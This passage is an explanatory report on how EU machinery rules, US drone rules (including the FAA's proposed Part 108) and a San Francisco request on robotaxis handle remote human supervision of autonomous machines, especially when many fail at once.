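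EU Regulation 2023/1230 on machinery, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers autonomous mobile machines such as robots in a warehouse or a quarry, but not aircraft. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function that remotely alerts a supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need intervention. Through this function the supervisor may only stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see its surroundings directly or through cameras. The machine must not operate when the function is inactive.

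These requirements apply to each machine. Someone responsible for ten robots could have a compliant function for each and still receive ten alerts at once, and the regulation does not specify which to answer first or how soon. Steering a stuck robot past a chair, as the Australian operator wanted to do, would need a form of remote control beyond this function.

US drone rules depend mainly on whether the pilot can see the aircraft. In February 2026, a company still needed a waiver or exemption from the FAA to fly drones beyond the pilot's sight, according to GAO's *Transforming Aviation* (2026). To get one, it had to show, among other things, how its drones would detect and avoid other aircraft. That requirement would not test whether its staff could cope if six drones lost contact at once.

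In August 2025, the FAA proposed replacing these individual permissions with general rules, called Part 108. An operations supervisor would have overall responsibility for a company's flights, while flight coordinators would oversee individual flights. This resembles the division between commander and pilot in the emergency services, except that a coordinator would rely on automation and might oversee several aircraft. Companies would still have to work out how many drones a coordinator can handle when several need attention.

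San Francisco's request to the California regulator deals with simultaneous failures more directly than any of these rules. SFMTA wants robotaxi companies to write emergency plans that match the size of their fleets, test them in exercises with city agencies, and update them as they expand. Such an exercise could send the remote staff a hundred requests in five minutes and measure how long the last car waits and whether anyone answers the fire department's call in the meantime. Under the request, companies would also have to disclose the number, location and duration of stops.
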